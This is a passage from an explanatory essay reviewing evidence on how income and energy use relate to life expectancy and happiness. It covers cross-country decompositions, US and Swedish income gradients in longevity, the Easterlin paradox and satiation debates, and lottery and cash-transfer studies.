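1. Fit a straight line between life expectancy and one possible driver, such as the logarithm of primary energy per person, across countries in 1971.
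2. Fit a second line for 2014, letting both its height and its slope differ.
3. Multiply the average of the two slopes by each country's change in the driver. This is the part of the gain that goes with the driver.
4. Assign the rest to the movement of the line, apart from each country's change in distance from the line, which averages out to zero across countries.

In symbols, where y is life expectancy, x the driver, a the height of the line, b its slope and e a country's distance from it, with bars marking averages of the two years:

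Δy = (Δa + Δb × x̄) + b̄ × Δx + Δe

Suppose that in both 1971 and 2014, each doubling of energy use is associated with four more years of life expectancy, and that life expectancy at any given level of energy use rises by ten years between those dates. If the average country doubles its energy use over that period, its life expectancy rises by 14 years, of which four (29%) are associated with the increase in energy use and ten with the rise at a given level of use.

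The real results were as follows. The last column converts the percentages into years, using the total of 14.

| Possible driver | Share of the gain in life expectancy | Years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Carbon emissions | 22% | 3 |
| Primary energy | 26% | 4 |
| Income at market exchange rates | 29% | 4 |
| Food supply | 45% | 6 |
| Income adjusted for local prices | 53% | 7 |
| Household electricity | 60% | 8 |

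The shares add up to far more than 100% because Steinberger and colleagues tested each driver separately. A country that got richer usually also got more food and electricity. The method counts the same extra years of life toward all three, so we can't use it to tell which of them raised life expectancy.

Adjusting for local prices nearly doubles income's share, to 53%. This is reasonable, since the food and housing a family can afford depend on what things cost where they live. The adjusted share is far above Preston's 10 to 25%. The two estimates cover different decades, and the major spread of antibiotics and vaccines happened mostly during Preston's period.

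Steinberger and colleagues overstate their result when they say that weak coupling over time can disprove a causal link, and that fossil fuels have therefore not contributed significantly to human development. The movement of the line includes everything that the driver doesn't capture, such as medicines that high-energy economies developed and then exported. Primary energy growth also accounts for 44% of the growth in household electricity, the driver with the largest share of the gains in life expectancy. But the method relies on slopes between countries, which Pritchett and Summers found to be inflated, so the true contribution of energy could be even smaller than 26%. The result does support the narrower claim that life expectancy in the average country rose far more than its growth in energy use would have predicted.

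### Rich and poor within one country

Rich Americans live longer than middle-income Americans, even if extra national income adds little to life expectancy in rich countries. In *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States, 2001-2014*, Chetty, Stepner and colleagues (2016) linked tax records to nearly seven million deaths. They ranked people by household income against others of the same age and sex, and estimated how long a 40-year-old at each rank would live if death rates stayed as they were.

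Men in the poorest 1% could expect to live to 72.7 and men in the richest 1% to 87.3, a gap of 14.6 years. For women the gap was 10.1 years, from 78.8 to 88.9. Above the lowest two percentiles, life expectancy rose almost linearly with income rank and did not level off at the top.

Much of the conflict with the country curve disappears once ranks are converted into dollars. Chetty and colleagues found that three very different steps in income all went with 0.7 to 0.9 extra years:

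| Step in household income | Number of doublings | Years per doubling (using 0.8 years) |
|---|---:|---:|
| $14,000 to $20,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| $161,000 to $224,000 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| $224,000 to $1.95 million | 3.1 | 0.3 |

The first two steps fit a logarithmic curve well. The third falls far below it, so at the very top there is flattening even on a logarithmic axis. Rank hides this, because the top few percentiles cover an enormous range of incomes. (Chetty and colleagues also gave everyone who reached 90 the same death rates after that age, which could have shrunk differences at the top, but the results were similar when they dropped this assumption up to age 100.)

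Income may not cause all of the American gradient, because illness can also make people poor. To limit this effect, Chetty and colleagues used income from two years before the year in which they counted deaths, or from age 61 for older people. This accounts for someone who stops work in the last months of cancer, but not for someone whose poor health has held down their earnings since childhood.

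People with high incomes also differ from others in ways that affect health. Among the poorest quarter of Americans, life expectancy was lower in areas where more of them smoked (a correlation of −0.69), but it was not significantly correlated with access to medical care. In New York, this group's life expectancy was 81.8 years. Life expectancy in this group varied much more by place than it would if it depended on income alone.

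*The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades* (Hagen, Laun and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap in life expectancy between the top and bottom of the income distribution grew from 3.5 years in the 1960s to 10.9 in the 2010s for men, and from 3.8 years in the 1970s to 8.6 in the 2010s for women. Yet Swedish incomes became more equal until the early 1990s, and the welfare state expanded. If higher income itself lengthened lives, the gap should have narrowed during those decades.

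Hagen and colleagues think a third factor affects both income and lifespan, and the causes of death suggest that habits are involved. Rich and poor gained almost equally as deaths from treatable diseases fell, but the rich gained much more from the fall in deaths from preventable ones. In 1968, the poorest fifth of Swedish men had slightly lower odds of smoking than the richest fifth. By 2017, their odds were more than four times as high. This makes it hard to attribute the American gap to the effect of money, though income may still matter, especially in a country without Sweden's public health care.

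Relative position could also explain both patterns if low status harms health through stress, whatever a person's absolute income. A pay rise would then help someone who overtakes their neighbours, but if everyone's pay doubled, nobody would move up and nobody would live longer. Life expectancy would rise steeply with income within each country but would not rise with average income across countries. Chetty and colleagues found no significant correlation between local income inequality and how long poor people lived, which counts against the idea that wider gaps do more harm. This is weaker evidence against an effect of rank itself, because someone is at the bottom however small the gaps are.

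An extra dollar adds more to life expectancy in a poor household than in a rich one. Two countries with the same average income can therefore have different life expectancies if one shares its income more equally.

### Whether biology flattens the top of the curve

Rich countries have few early deaths left to prevent. In the poorest quarter of countries in 1990, 114 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday, and saving all of them would have added about six years to life expectancy. In the richest quarter, only 9 of every 1,000 died, and saving them would have added less than one year, so further gains there have to come mostly from older people living longer.

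Those gains are harder to get because the risk of dying rises exponentially with age. If that risk doubles about every eight years, halving the death rate at every adult age gives a 70-year-old the risk that a 62-year-old had before, and adds a little under eight years to life. Adding about as many years again requires another halving. Medical progress therefore has diminishing returns even if there is no fixed maximum age.

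Demographers disagree about whether life expectancy can keep rising as fast as it has. Oeppen and Vaupel, in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), showed that women's life expectancy in the country where they lived longest had risen by about 2.5 years a decade since 1840, repeatedly passing supposed limits. Olshansky and colleagues, in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), found that gains in the longest-lived countries had slowed since 1990. They think it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men will reach 100 unless medicine can slow ageing itself.

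In *Cohort Mortality Forecasts Indicate Signs of Deceleration in Life Expectancy Gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) forecast life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries. For people born between 1939 and 2000, they forecast life expectancy gains 37 to 52% slower than for those born earlier in the century. More than half of the slowdown comes from children under five, among whom deaths had already become rare. The slowdown therefore mostly reflects a fall in child deaths that these countries can't repeat, and is only weak evidence that old people are approaching a biological limit. Most people in these cohorts are also still alive, and a treatment that slowed ageing would make the forecasts wrong.

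Life expectancy among the richest Americans gives some idea of how much further national averages could rise. Between 2001 and 2014, it rose by 2.3 years for men and 2.9 for women in the top 5%, or roughly two years a decade. That is slower than Oeppen and Vaupel's historical pace, but this group could already expect to live well into their eighties. Costa Rica's average of 80.8 years is several years below what some large groups already reach, even allowing for the fact that it is measured from birth, which lowers it slightly by comparison.

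## Surveys of income and happiness

Rich people live longer than poor people and report being more satisfied with their lives. The same is true of people in rich countries compared with people in poor ones. In 1974, however, the economist Richard Easterlin found that happiness did not seem to rise as a country grew richer, a contradiction economists call the Easterlin paradox. The one long series of surveys he had showed happiness rising for some years and then falling back.

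### What a doubling of income adds

Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, measured the gap between richer and poorer people using the Gallup World Poll, with data from over 150 countries between 2009 and 2019. The poll asks people to imagine a ladder numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to say which step they are on. Other things equal, people's answers rose by 0.4 points for each unit of log income:

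difference in points = 0.4 × ln(higher income ÷ lower income)

A doubling of income therefore goes with 0.28 points, whatever the starting income. A fixed sum adds much less to a high income than to a low one:

| Extra income a year | Points added at $15,000 | Points added at $150,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $1,000 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| $15,000 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| $150,000 | 0.96 | 0.28 |

This curve never levels off, but it is very shallow. Going from 5 to 8 on the ladder through income alone would take about 1,800 times as much, or $27 million a year for someone who started on $15,000. Hardly anyone in a survey earns that much, so nobody knows if the curve extends that far. The curve also compares different people, so it shows what a person would gain from more money only if income causes the differences between them.

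### The Easterlin paradox

*The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2020) states the paradox in terms of long-term trends. At any one time, happiness varies with income, both among and within countries, but the long-term growth rates of happiness and income are not significantly related. Easterlin and his co-authors first separated trends from short-run fluctuations in 2010, when they also added more poor countries to the analysis.

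Happiness usually falls in a recession and recovers along with the economy. In a survey that runs for only a few years, growth can appear to raise happiness even if happiness ends the business cycle where it began. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, therefore recommends estimating each country's trend over at least ten years, and preferably over a full cycle, before comparing countries.

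O'Connor reports that even the largest estimate in a 2022 study of up to 123 countries implies a tiny effect, because a country would have to grow one percentage point a year faster for about 100 years to raise its average happiness by one point. But that extra growth would multiply income by 2.7, and the formula above predicts a rise of only 0.4 points from that. The largest long-run estimate is therefore bigger than the difference between richer and poorer people would suggest, so it doesn't support the paradox. Evidence for the paradox has to come from the smaller estimates and the lack of a significant correlation.

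A lack of correlation is also hard to interpret when the expected effect is so small. With a slope of 0.4, survey scores in two countries whose growth rates differ by one percentage point would diverge by 0.04 points in ten years and 0.12 in thirty. A rise in unemployment or a change in the order of the survey questions could easily hide such a change.

Countries that grew very fast provide a better test. In O'Connor's data, Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, which should have raised life satisfaction by about 0.6 points, but it fell. In India, satisfaction stagnated despite rapid growth. In Brazil, income more than doubled and satisfaction rose modestly, roughly as the formula predicts. Satisfaction also rose with income in South Africa and Russia, but O'Connor treats them as likely exceptions because South Africa ended apartheid and Russia left communism.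 This is reasonable, but political change can also hide a benefit of growth, so the countries where satisfaction fell deserve the same scrutiny.

A similar choice affects the main test. Easterlin and O'Connor analysed 13 formerly communist countries separately because their surveys began after the collapse of communism and so recorded only the recovery. Including them makes growth look better for happiness. Critics can fairly object to leaving out countries where income and happiness both rose, though among these 13, happiness did not recover faster in those that grew faster.

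### The search for a satiation point

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied to Easterlin in 2008, arguing that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income and that growth over time fits the same pattern. By then, several economists had adopted a weaker version of his claim, that income matters only until people have met their basic needs. They put the threshold between $8,000 and $25,000 per person, often just by looking at a plot.

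Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, tested this claim by fitting two connected lines, one for countries below a cut-off income k and one for those above it:

wellbeing = α + β × (ln income − ln k)

If income stopped mattering above a cut-off k, the slope β would be zero for countries richer than k. Estimated separately on each side of a $15,000 cut-off, using ladder answers from 155 countries, the slope was 0.25 below the cut-off and 0.67 above it, in units of the typical spread of answers within a country. A doubling of income thus went with a larger rise in satisfaction among rich countries than among poor ones. Cut-offs of $8,000 and $25,000 gave similar results. Estimates from some smaller surveys were too imprecise to show whether the slope above the cut-off was zero.

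They repeated the test on individuals in 98 countries. The slope was steeper above a household income of $15,000 in 61 countries and shallower in 37. In an American poll of 1,014 people, the share who called themselves very happy rose from 35% of those earning less than $10,000 to 60% at $75,000–$100,000 and 83% at $250,000–$500,000. All those earning more than $500,000 said they were very happy, but there were only eight of them.

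*A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction* sorts countries into income groups and finds that satisfaction flattens above about $15,000 per person and may decline above $26,000 to $30,000. This conflicts directly with Stevenson and Wolfers, because diminishing returns per dollar can't explain a decline.

Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers hold constant. Across countries, Oparina and colleagues found a slope of 0.6 points per unit of log income before adding controls. Once they accounted for social variables such as health and social support, income had no significant effect of its own in rich countries. But higher incomes help pay for health care and sewers, so this result doesn't show that rich countries gained nothing from their wealth.

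Oparina and colleagues found that in poor countries, income raised happiness with or without these controls, both between countries and over time. O'Connor regards their result over time as a short-run relationship. In the 2022 study, the long-run relationship was even smaller in 71 less-developed countries than in developed ones, and neither relationship was statistically significant. A decade of data is too little to settle this, but the case for growth is stronger in poor countries than in rich ones.

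O'Connor also worries that the ladder question makes people think about wealth and power. This probably doesn't explain the gap between rich and poor countries, because Stevenson and Wolfers found a steeper slope when people rated their life satisfaction instead (0.44 against 0.33). However, they had those answers for only 86 countries.

Broader measures of wellbeing can rank countries very differently. The Global Flourishing Study, which published its first main results in 2025, surveys people in rich and poor countries about meaning, character and relationships as well as satisfaction. Indonesia scored well above Japan, which is much richer. Indonesians may have more of some goods that income doesn't buy, or people in the two countries may use the scales differently.

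### The $75,000 plateau

The best-known threshold comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton, who reported in 2010 that Americans' emotional wellbeing stopped improving at a household income of about $75,000, although their ratings of their lives as a whole kept rising. They used more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey from 2008 and 2009. It asked yes-or-no questions about whether people had felt happiness, enjoyment, worry or sadness during a lot of the previous day, and whether they had smiled a lot. People in the top two income bands, $90,000 to $120,000 and above $120,000, had indistinguishable scores. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) point out in *Income and emotional well-being* that $75,000 is the midpoint of the next band down.

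Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no plateau in happiness as income rose. His app asked people "How do you feel right now?" at random moments, and they answered on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". He collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans with household incomes of at least $10,000. Mood rose linearly with the logarithm of income, with almost the same slope below $80,000 (0.109) as above it (0.110). Only 1.2% of the sample earned over $500,000, and Killingsworth pooled them into one group, so his results don't show how mood changes with income among the very rich. The sample was also not representative, with a median age of 33 and only 36% men, although its spread of incomes closely matched the census.

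A ceiling effect in the yes-or-no questions explains much of the difference. Someone who was mildly content yesterday and someone who was delighted would both say they had felt happy. Killingsworth notes that even in the lowest income group, over 70% of responses about positive feelings were at the maximum, which left little room for richer people to score higher. On his own scale, 5.5% of responses were at the maximum.

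Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the app data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They compared people at the same percentile of happiness in each income band, rather than comparing averages. They set the threshold at $100,000 to allow for inflation.

| Percentile of happiness | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5th (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
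| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, happiness rose quickly with income up to $100,000 and barely rose beyond that. Among people in the middle of the happiness range it rose steadily, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000 than below. Killingsworth and colleagues concluded that the 2010 questions had really measured unhappiness, because the questions could identify miserable people but couldn't distinguish degrees of happiness. The researchers suggested that income above $100,000 may not relieve miseries such as bereavement or clinical depression.

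Even this smaller plateau is doubtful. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the three researchers took the threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from the new data. Their method also allowed happiness to jump at $100,000. It did so among the least happy, which no theory of a plateau predicts. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, a bend did not fit the data clearly better than a straight line. If there was any flattening, it came above $200,000, where there were few people.

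Rohrer and Wenz (2024) point out in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions* that the people at the 15th percentile of happiness among those earning $50,000 are different from the people at that percentile among those earning $200,000. Even if happiness at the 15th percentile is flat between high incomes, a raise could still make an unhappy person happier. It might lift that person into the happier majority while some other misfortune puts someone else at the bottom.

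*Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* describes two other studies of daily mood, one using the American Time Use Survey and one using a large German panel, in which higher income was not associated with more daily happiness. According to Killingsworth, the American study did find that people with higher incomes felt less sadness, and both studies relied on remembered feelings.

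Jebb, Tay, Diener and Oishi (2018) estimated satiation points by world region from Gallup data. Killingsworth says that they found a plateau in daily feelings at around $75,000 and one in life evaluation at a higher income. The yes-or-no questions could explain the first plateau but not the second, because life evaluation is measured on the ladder. Stevenson and Wolfers used the same poll, but their test could have missed a plateau that high. Most people above a cut-off of $15,000 earn far less than $75,000, and they could keep the overall slope positive even if life evaluation stopped rising at the highest incomes.

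### The very rich

In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth compared 33,269 Americans from his own sample with two groups of wealthy people. The wealthy groups came from a 2018 study in 17 countries and a 1985 survey of the Forbes list of the richest Americans, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024). Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* reports that people on low incomes averaged just above 4 on a 7-point scale of life satisfaction, and the wealthy groups close to 6. The gap in life satisfaction between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes.

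A gap that large doesn't mean money starts to matter more at the top. If the low earners made $15,000 and the middle earners $75,000, the middle earners made five times as much. On a logarithmic curve, a happiness gap three times as large would require an income 125 times (5 × 5 × 5) that of the middle earners, or about $9.4 million a year. Some people on the Forbes list could have had incomes that large.

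The evidence is thin, however. The Forbes group had 49 people, each worth over $125 million according to Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, and the other group had 2,129. Rich people who agree to answer questions about happiness may be happier than those who refuse. The comparison also mixes wealth with income, Americans with people from other countries, and answers given decades apart. Killingsworth published the study himself without peer review, according to Xataka On's *To No One's Surprise, a Recent Study Has Revealed That Money Does*. The result makes a plateau at a few hundred thousand dollars less likely, but provides little evidence of how steeply happiness rises with income beyond that.

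### Adaptation and social comparison

Easterlin explained his paradox by the standards that people use to judge their lives. In adaptation, the standard follows a person's own past. In social comparison, the standard depends on what other people have. A simple formula shows how comparison could cancel individual gains:

satisfaction = a + b × ln(own income) − c × ln(average income of others)

If b is 0.4 and c is 0.3, someone whose income doubles while everyone else's stays the same gains 0.28 points. If everyone's income doubles, each person gains only 0.07. If c equals b, doubling everyone's income makes nobody more satisfied, although the rich are still more satisfied than the poor.

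Adaptation alone can't explain the pattern. If people fully adapted to their incomes, those who had been rich for years would be no more satisfied than those who had been poor for years. Comparison with neighbours explains differences within a country but not between countries. If Nigerians compared themselves only with other Nigerians, and Danes only with other Danes, the two groups would be about equally satisfied.

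Easterlin answered that north-western Europe industrialised first and was also the first to introduce job protection and social safety nets. On this view, those policies made people happier, and the correlation with national income is largely a historical accident. The correlation could also arise because people in poor countries compare themselves with people abroad as well as with their compatriots. But income may itself improve lives, as Stevenson and Wolfers's results suggest, and poor countries could not easily have paid for a safety net like Denmark's.

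*Income and Well-Being* compares the effects of household income with those of average income in the surrounding county. People with higher household incomes reported more satisfaction and fewer negative emotions. People in counties with higher average incomes also reported fewer negative emotions, but not significantly more happiness or satisfaction. This may be because cold and hunger hurt regardless of what the neighbours have, while satisfaction depends more on how people's incomes compare with their neighbours'. Higher prices in rich counties could produce a similar result.

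Growth can also cause harms, such as pollution, congestion and loss of trust, that offset its benefits. O'Connor cites several studies in which happiness was more likely to rise with growth when inequality was not increasing and people continued to trust one another. In China, rising unemployment and cuts to welfare may have cancelled out the gains in happiness from higher incomes.

If comparison explains most of the paradox, rich societies could in principle consume less without becoming less satisfied, provided everyone cut back together. The transition could still be painful. O'Connor also cites evidence that happiness falls more in a downturn than it rises in a comparable period of growth.

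### What the correlation can't show

As with life expectancy, a correlation with income doesn't show what giving people money would do. Cheerful people may earn more, and a secure childhood could improve both mood and earnings. Killingsworth found that most of the link remained after he accounted for age, gender, marriage and education, but differences in temperament or health could still help explain it.

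His evidence on why richer people feel better also doesn't show what causes what. People's sense of control over their lives statistically accounted for 74% of the link between income and mood. Money might give people control, for instance by letting them leave a bad job, but people who already feel in control might also be better at getting well-paid work.

Income also explains little of the variation between people. In Killingsworth's data, log income had a correlation of 0.09 with mood and 0.17 with life satisfaction, so it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in mood and about 3% of the variation in life satisfaction. Median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. In the 2010 study, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much for mood as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache.

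The link between income and mood also varies with how much people care about money. Mood rose with income over four times as steeply among people who thought money was important as among those who did not. Thinking money important went with lower happiness among low earners and higher happiness among high earners. Perhaps people who value money spend it better, or people come to value money more when they have more of it.

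These surveys also measure income rather than energy. A family that spends a raise on childcare uses much less energy than one that spends it on flights, so satisfaction can rise steadily with income without contradicting Okulicz-Kozaryn and Altman's finding that it is unrelated to energy use. It is also unclear whether a point on one person's scale equals a point on another's. To measure the effect of money itself, researchers need to study people who became richer by chance, such as lottery winners.

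## Lottery wins and cash transfers

Cheerful people are no more likely to win a lottery than gloomy people with the same number of tickets. So if big winners are later more satisfied than similar players who won little, the money is probably the reason. In trials of cash transfers, researchers also choose who gets the money at random, so recipients and non-recipients have, on average, the same temperament, health and upbringing.

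These studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's answers vary. In the Swedish survey described next, one SD of life satisfaction was 1.93 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

### Swedish lottery winners

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. They matched each big winner in a subscription lottery with four non-winners of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets. They also compared scratch-card winners who had drawn different prizes under the same rules. The prizes totalled $277 million after tax, and most of the information came from people who won between $100,000 and $800,000. The invitation letter didn't mention lotteries, so few winners would have had their prize in mind as they answered.

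| Outcome | Effect of winning $100,000 (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.037 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | −0.01 to 0.04 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | −0.02 to 0.04 |

A $100,000 prize raises life satisfaction by about 0.07 points out of 10, but spread over 20 years it adds only about $6,000 a year to the median household's after-tax income of $47,000. On a logarithmic income scale, the results imply that doubling income raises life satisfaction by 0.26 SD (half a point) and happiness by 0.12 SD (a fifth of a point), though the effect on happiness could be zero.

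The effect of extra money on life satisfaction is about as large as the difference in life satisfaction between richer and poorer people in ordinary surveys. The effects on happiness and mental health are about a third as large as the corresponding survey differences. So survey comparisons seem to give a roughly correct estimate of how much money improves people's judgement of their lives, but they overestimate how much it improves their feelings. The contrast is surprisingly large because people's ratings of life satisfaction and happiness were strongly correlated (0.86).

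The winners did not fully get used to their money. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, $100,000 still raised life satisfaction by 0.058 SD. Winners spent their prizes slowly and cut their working hours only a little. When Lindqvist and colleagues held satisfaction with finances constant, the effect shrank by 73%, which suggests that winners were more satisfied mostly because they felt financially secure. This evidence is weaker than the main result, since chance determined the prizes but not how people felt about their finances.

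Among the poorest third of players, winning had a smaller effect than the survey differences would predict. Among the other two-thirds, the effect was similar to the prediction. The Swedish income curve is therefore probably steep at the bottom partly because of things other than money, such as illnesses that make people both poor and unhappy. If that is true elsewhere, surveys exaggerate how sharply the benefits of income diminish.

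A 1978 study by Brickman and colleagues is often cited as showing that lottery winners are no happier than anyone else. It compared 22 winners in Illinois, who had received an average of $1.18 million (in 2011 dollars), with 22 people from the same areas. It found no significant difference in happiness, but with so few people, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.4 SD to a gain of 0.7 SD. Several later studies reported gains in mental health that seem too large for the small prizes involved. One British estimate implies a gain of almost 3 SD per $100,000, which is not believable.

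### Ten thousand dollars in seven countries

Sweden is a rich country, so its lotteries can't show what money does for poor people. Dwyer and Dunn (2022), in *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness*, studied the same payment at very different incomes. Two wealthy donors gave $10,000 each to 200 people in seven countries, and Dwyer and Dunn compared the recipients with a control group who received nothing. Recipients had to spend the money within three months, according to Pinker, in *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?*

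The money made people happier, and the gains were three times as large in lower-income countries as in higher-income ones. Dwyer and Dunn detected a benefit among people with household incomes up to $123,000. The effects lasted at least six months, according to *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, a commentary on the experiment.

A threefold difference roughly fits a logarithmic curve if the two groups' incomes were not too far apart. On such a curve, $10,000 adds three times as much at a household income of $14,000 as at $50,000. Average incomes in rich and poor countries often differ by more than this, but the recipients in poor countries were probably better off than most of their compatriots. Basic Income Today's *Small study suggests money can buy happiness* reports that TED, the conference organisation, found recipients by inviting people on Twitter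 to apply for a "mystery experiment", and people in poor countries who responded were unlikely to be typical earners.

The $123,000 limit doesn't show that more money stops improving wellbeing above that income. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, an extra $10,000 adds about a quarter as much at $123,000 as at $30,000, and a study with 200 recipients can easily miss an effect that small. To test for a plateau, researchers would have to give rich people sums that are large relative to their incomes.

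### A thousand dollars a month in the United States

A much larger American trial gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023, while 2,000 others got $50 a month. The participants were aged 21 to 40, lived in Illinois or Texas, and had an average household income of about $29,900. As Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Does Income Affect Health?*, the invitations promised only "$50 per month or more" to avoid disappointing the control group, which would have made the cash look more beneficial than it was.

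In the first year, the payments reduced stress by almost 0.1 SD and made it much easier for people to afford enough food. Both benefits then faded, and by the second year the recipients were no less stressed than the control group. Miller and colleagues could rule out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 SD over the three years. Vivalt, Rhodes and Bartik found that subjective wellbeing in the same trial was also higher in the first year and then returned to the level of the control group.

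Recipients may have got used to the money. The first year also fell during the pandemic, when extra cash could have been unusually useful. Recipients may also have worried about the payments ending, since many had taken on higher rents and debt payments. That worry could help explain the lack of benefits in the third year, but the benefits had already disappeared in the second, when at least a year of payments remained.

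Two smaller American trials also found little effect on mental health. Miller and colleagues describe a programme in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month for less than a year. Recipients ate better but reported no better mental health. Another trial gave new mothers $333 a month, but the payments did not reduce their stress.

*Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard*, a post by one of the trial's researchers, reports no lasting gain in life satisfaction either. It adds that people prefer more cash to less, and that nobody seems to have turned the payments down. A desire theorist could therefore think the money made recipients better off for all three years, while a hedonist would find little benefit after the first.

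In the trial, Miller and colleagues found no improvement in physical health, either self-reported or measured by blood tests, and could rule out gains above 0.02 SD on an index of each. If income fully explained the correlation between income and health in their sample, the payments should have produced much larger gains. Deaths were too rare among people this young to measure an effect on mortality, but they cite an earlier study of Swedish lottery players that found no effect of prize size on mortality for up to ten years. Money alone probably explains little of the gap in adult life expectancy between rich and poor people within rich countries, unless it affects health over much longer periods or mainly in childhood.

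### Cash in poor countries

People in the American trial were poor by local standards, but a household on $29,900 a year is far richer than most families in the poorest countries. In *Paying for Happiness*, Kilburn, Handa and colleagues (2018) studied 3,365 extremely poor households in Malawi that had few members able to work. They randomly chose half of the village clusters to receive regular government payments. After 17 months, when families had received about a year's worth of payments, children's caregivers in these families were more satisfied with their lives and more hopeful about the future. Neither higher consumption nor better access to food explained the gain on its own.

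In Kenya, Haushofer and Shapiro tested cash transfers of at least $404, about twice what an average household consumed in a month. According to Miller and colleagues, the money improved food security and psychological wellbeing but not an index of health. In *Systematic Review on the Impact of Various Types of Universal Basic Income*, all seven studies of general mental health and psychological wellbeing in low- and middle-income countries reported improvements. However, Lindqvist and colleagues mention a trial in Ecuador that found no short-run gain in subjective wellbeing.

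The Kenyan result shows that a dollar improves wellbeing much more for a very poor family. If $404 had the same effect per dollar as a Swedish lottery prize, it would raise life satisfaction by about 0.00015 SD, far too little for any trial to detect, yet Haushofer and Shapiro detected a gain. The two studies measured different outcomes after different lengths of time, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

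This is strong evidence of diminishing returns per dollar, but it fits a plateau as well as it fits a logarithmic curve.

### Gains per doubling of income

A logarithmic curve predicts the same gain from each doubling of income. The American payments came to $11,400 a year after subtracting the $50 that the control group received. They raised the average household's income by 38%, or a little under half a doubling. The table gives the results for the two studies that allow this calculation.

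| Country and outcome | Household income before | Gain per doubling of income |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sweden, life satisfaction | $47,000 | 0.26 SD |
| Sweden, happiness | $47,000 | 0.12 SD (could be zero) |
| United States, lower stress in the first year | $29,900 | about 0.2 SD |
| United States, mental health over three years | $29,900 | less than 0.06 SD |

The Swedish result is evidence against a plateau in life satisfaction at ordinary incomes in a rich country. It is weaker evidence about the exact shape of the curve. Lindqvist and colleagues assumed that every dollar won had the same effect, but a logarithmic curve would look almost the same over this range. Even for someone who wins $400,000, the last dollar would raise life satisfaction by about 77% as much as the first.

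The American result is harder to fit to either curve. At the Swedish rate, the payments should have raised life satisfaction by about 0.12 SD for as long as they lasted. A plateau can't explain why they didn't, because the Americans were poorer than the Swedes and should have been further from it.

The most likely explanation is that the Swedish money lasted. The Americans' three years of payments totaled $34,200, or only about $2,000 a year if spread over two decades. At the Swedish rate, that would raise life satisfaction by about 0.025 SD, which the trial could easily have missed. But the Americans didn't spread the money out. According to a summary in Miller's *New Research*, they spent roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of it, and the payments may not have improved their finances for long. Their consumption rose for three years, but their satisfaction rose for only one year.

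People may care less about the extra things they buy than about knowing they can pay for whatever happens. If so, part of the benefit of being rich comes from having savings, which takes hardly any energy or material. The two countries differ in many other ways, so a comparison of two studies can only suggest this explanation.

The length of follow-up matters a great deal. If the American researchers had stopped after a year, they would have reported that cash makes people less stressed and more satisfied. Dwyer and Dunn found effects that lasted at least six months, and Kilburn and colleagues followed up after 17 months, so either gain might have faded later. The Swedish study surveyed nobody within five years of winning, so it could have missed short-lived effects.

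### When everyone gets richer

A lottery winner becomes richer both than before and than the neighbours. Any part of the gain in wellbeing that came from social comparison would disappear if everyone won, so Lindqvist and colleagues doubt that their results can resolve the Easterlin paradox.

People's comparisons with their neighbours can also distort trials. If researchers give cash to some families in a village and use the others as the control group, envy could make the control group less satisfied, which would inflate the measured benefit. Kilburn and colleagues avoided this by comparing whole clusters of villages. But their recipients still had neighbours who got nothing, and their wellbeing scale included a question about how people were doing relative to others. Suppose that for each recipient who gains 0.2 points, four neighbours each lose 0.05. Average wellbeing in the village would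 not change, but comparing recipients with similar families elsewhere would still show a 0.2-point gain. Neighbours could also benefit, for instance if recipients spend the money in local shops.

One lottery winner can buy a house by a lake without making such houses more expensive, but if everyone in the country won the same prize, they would bid up the price. On the other hand, general growth can pay for public goods such as hospitals and sewers, which a windfall doesn't provide. For these reasons, the Swedish results don't contradict the finding by Oparina and colleagues that national income has no significant independent effect on happiness in rich countries.

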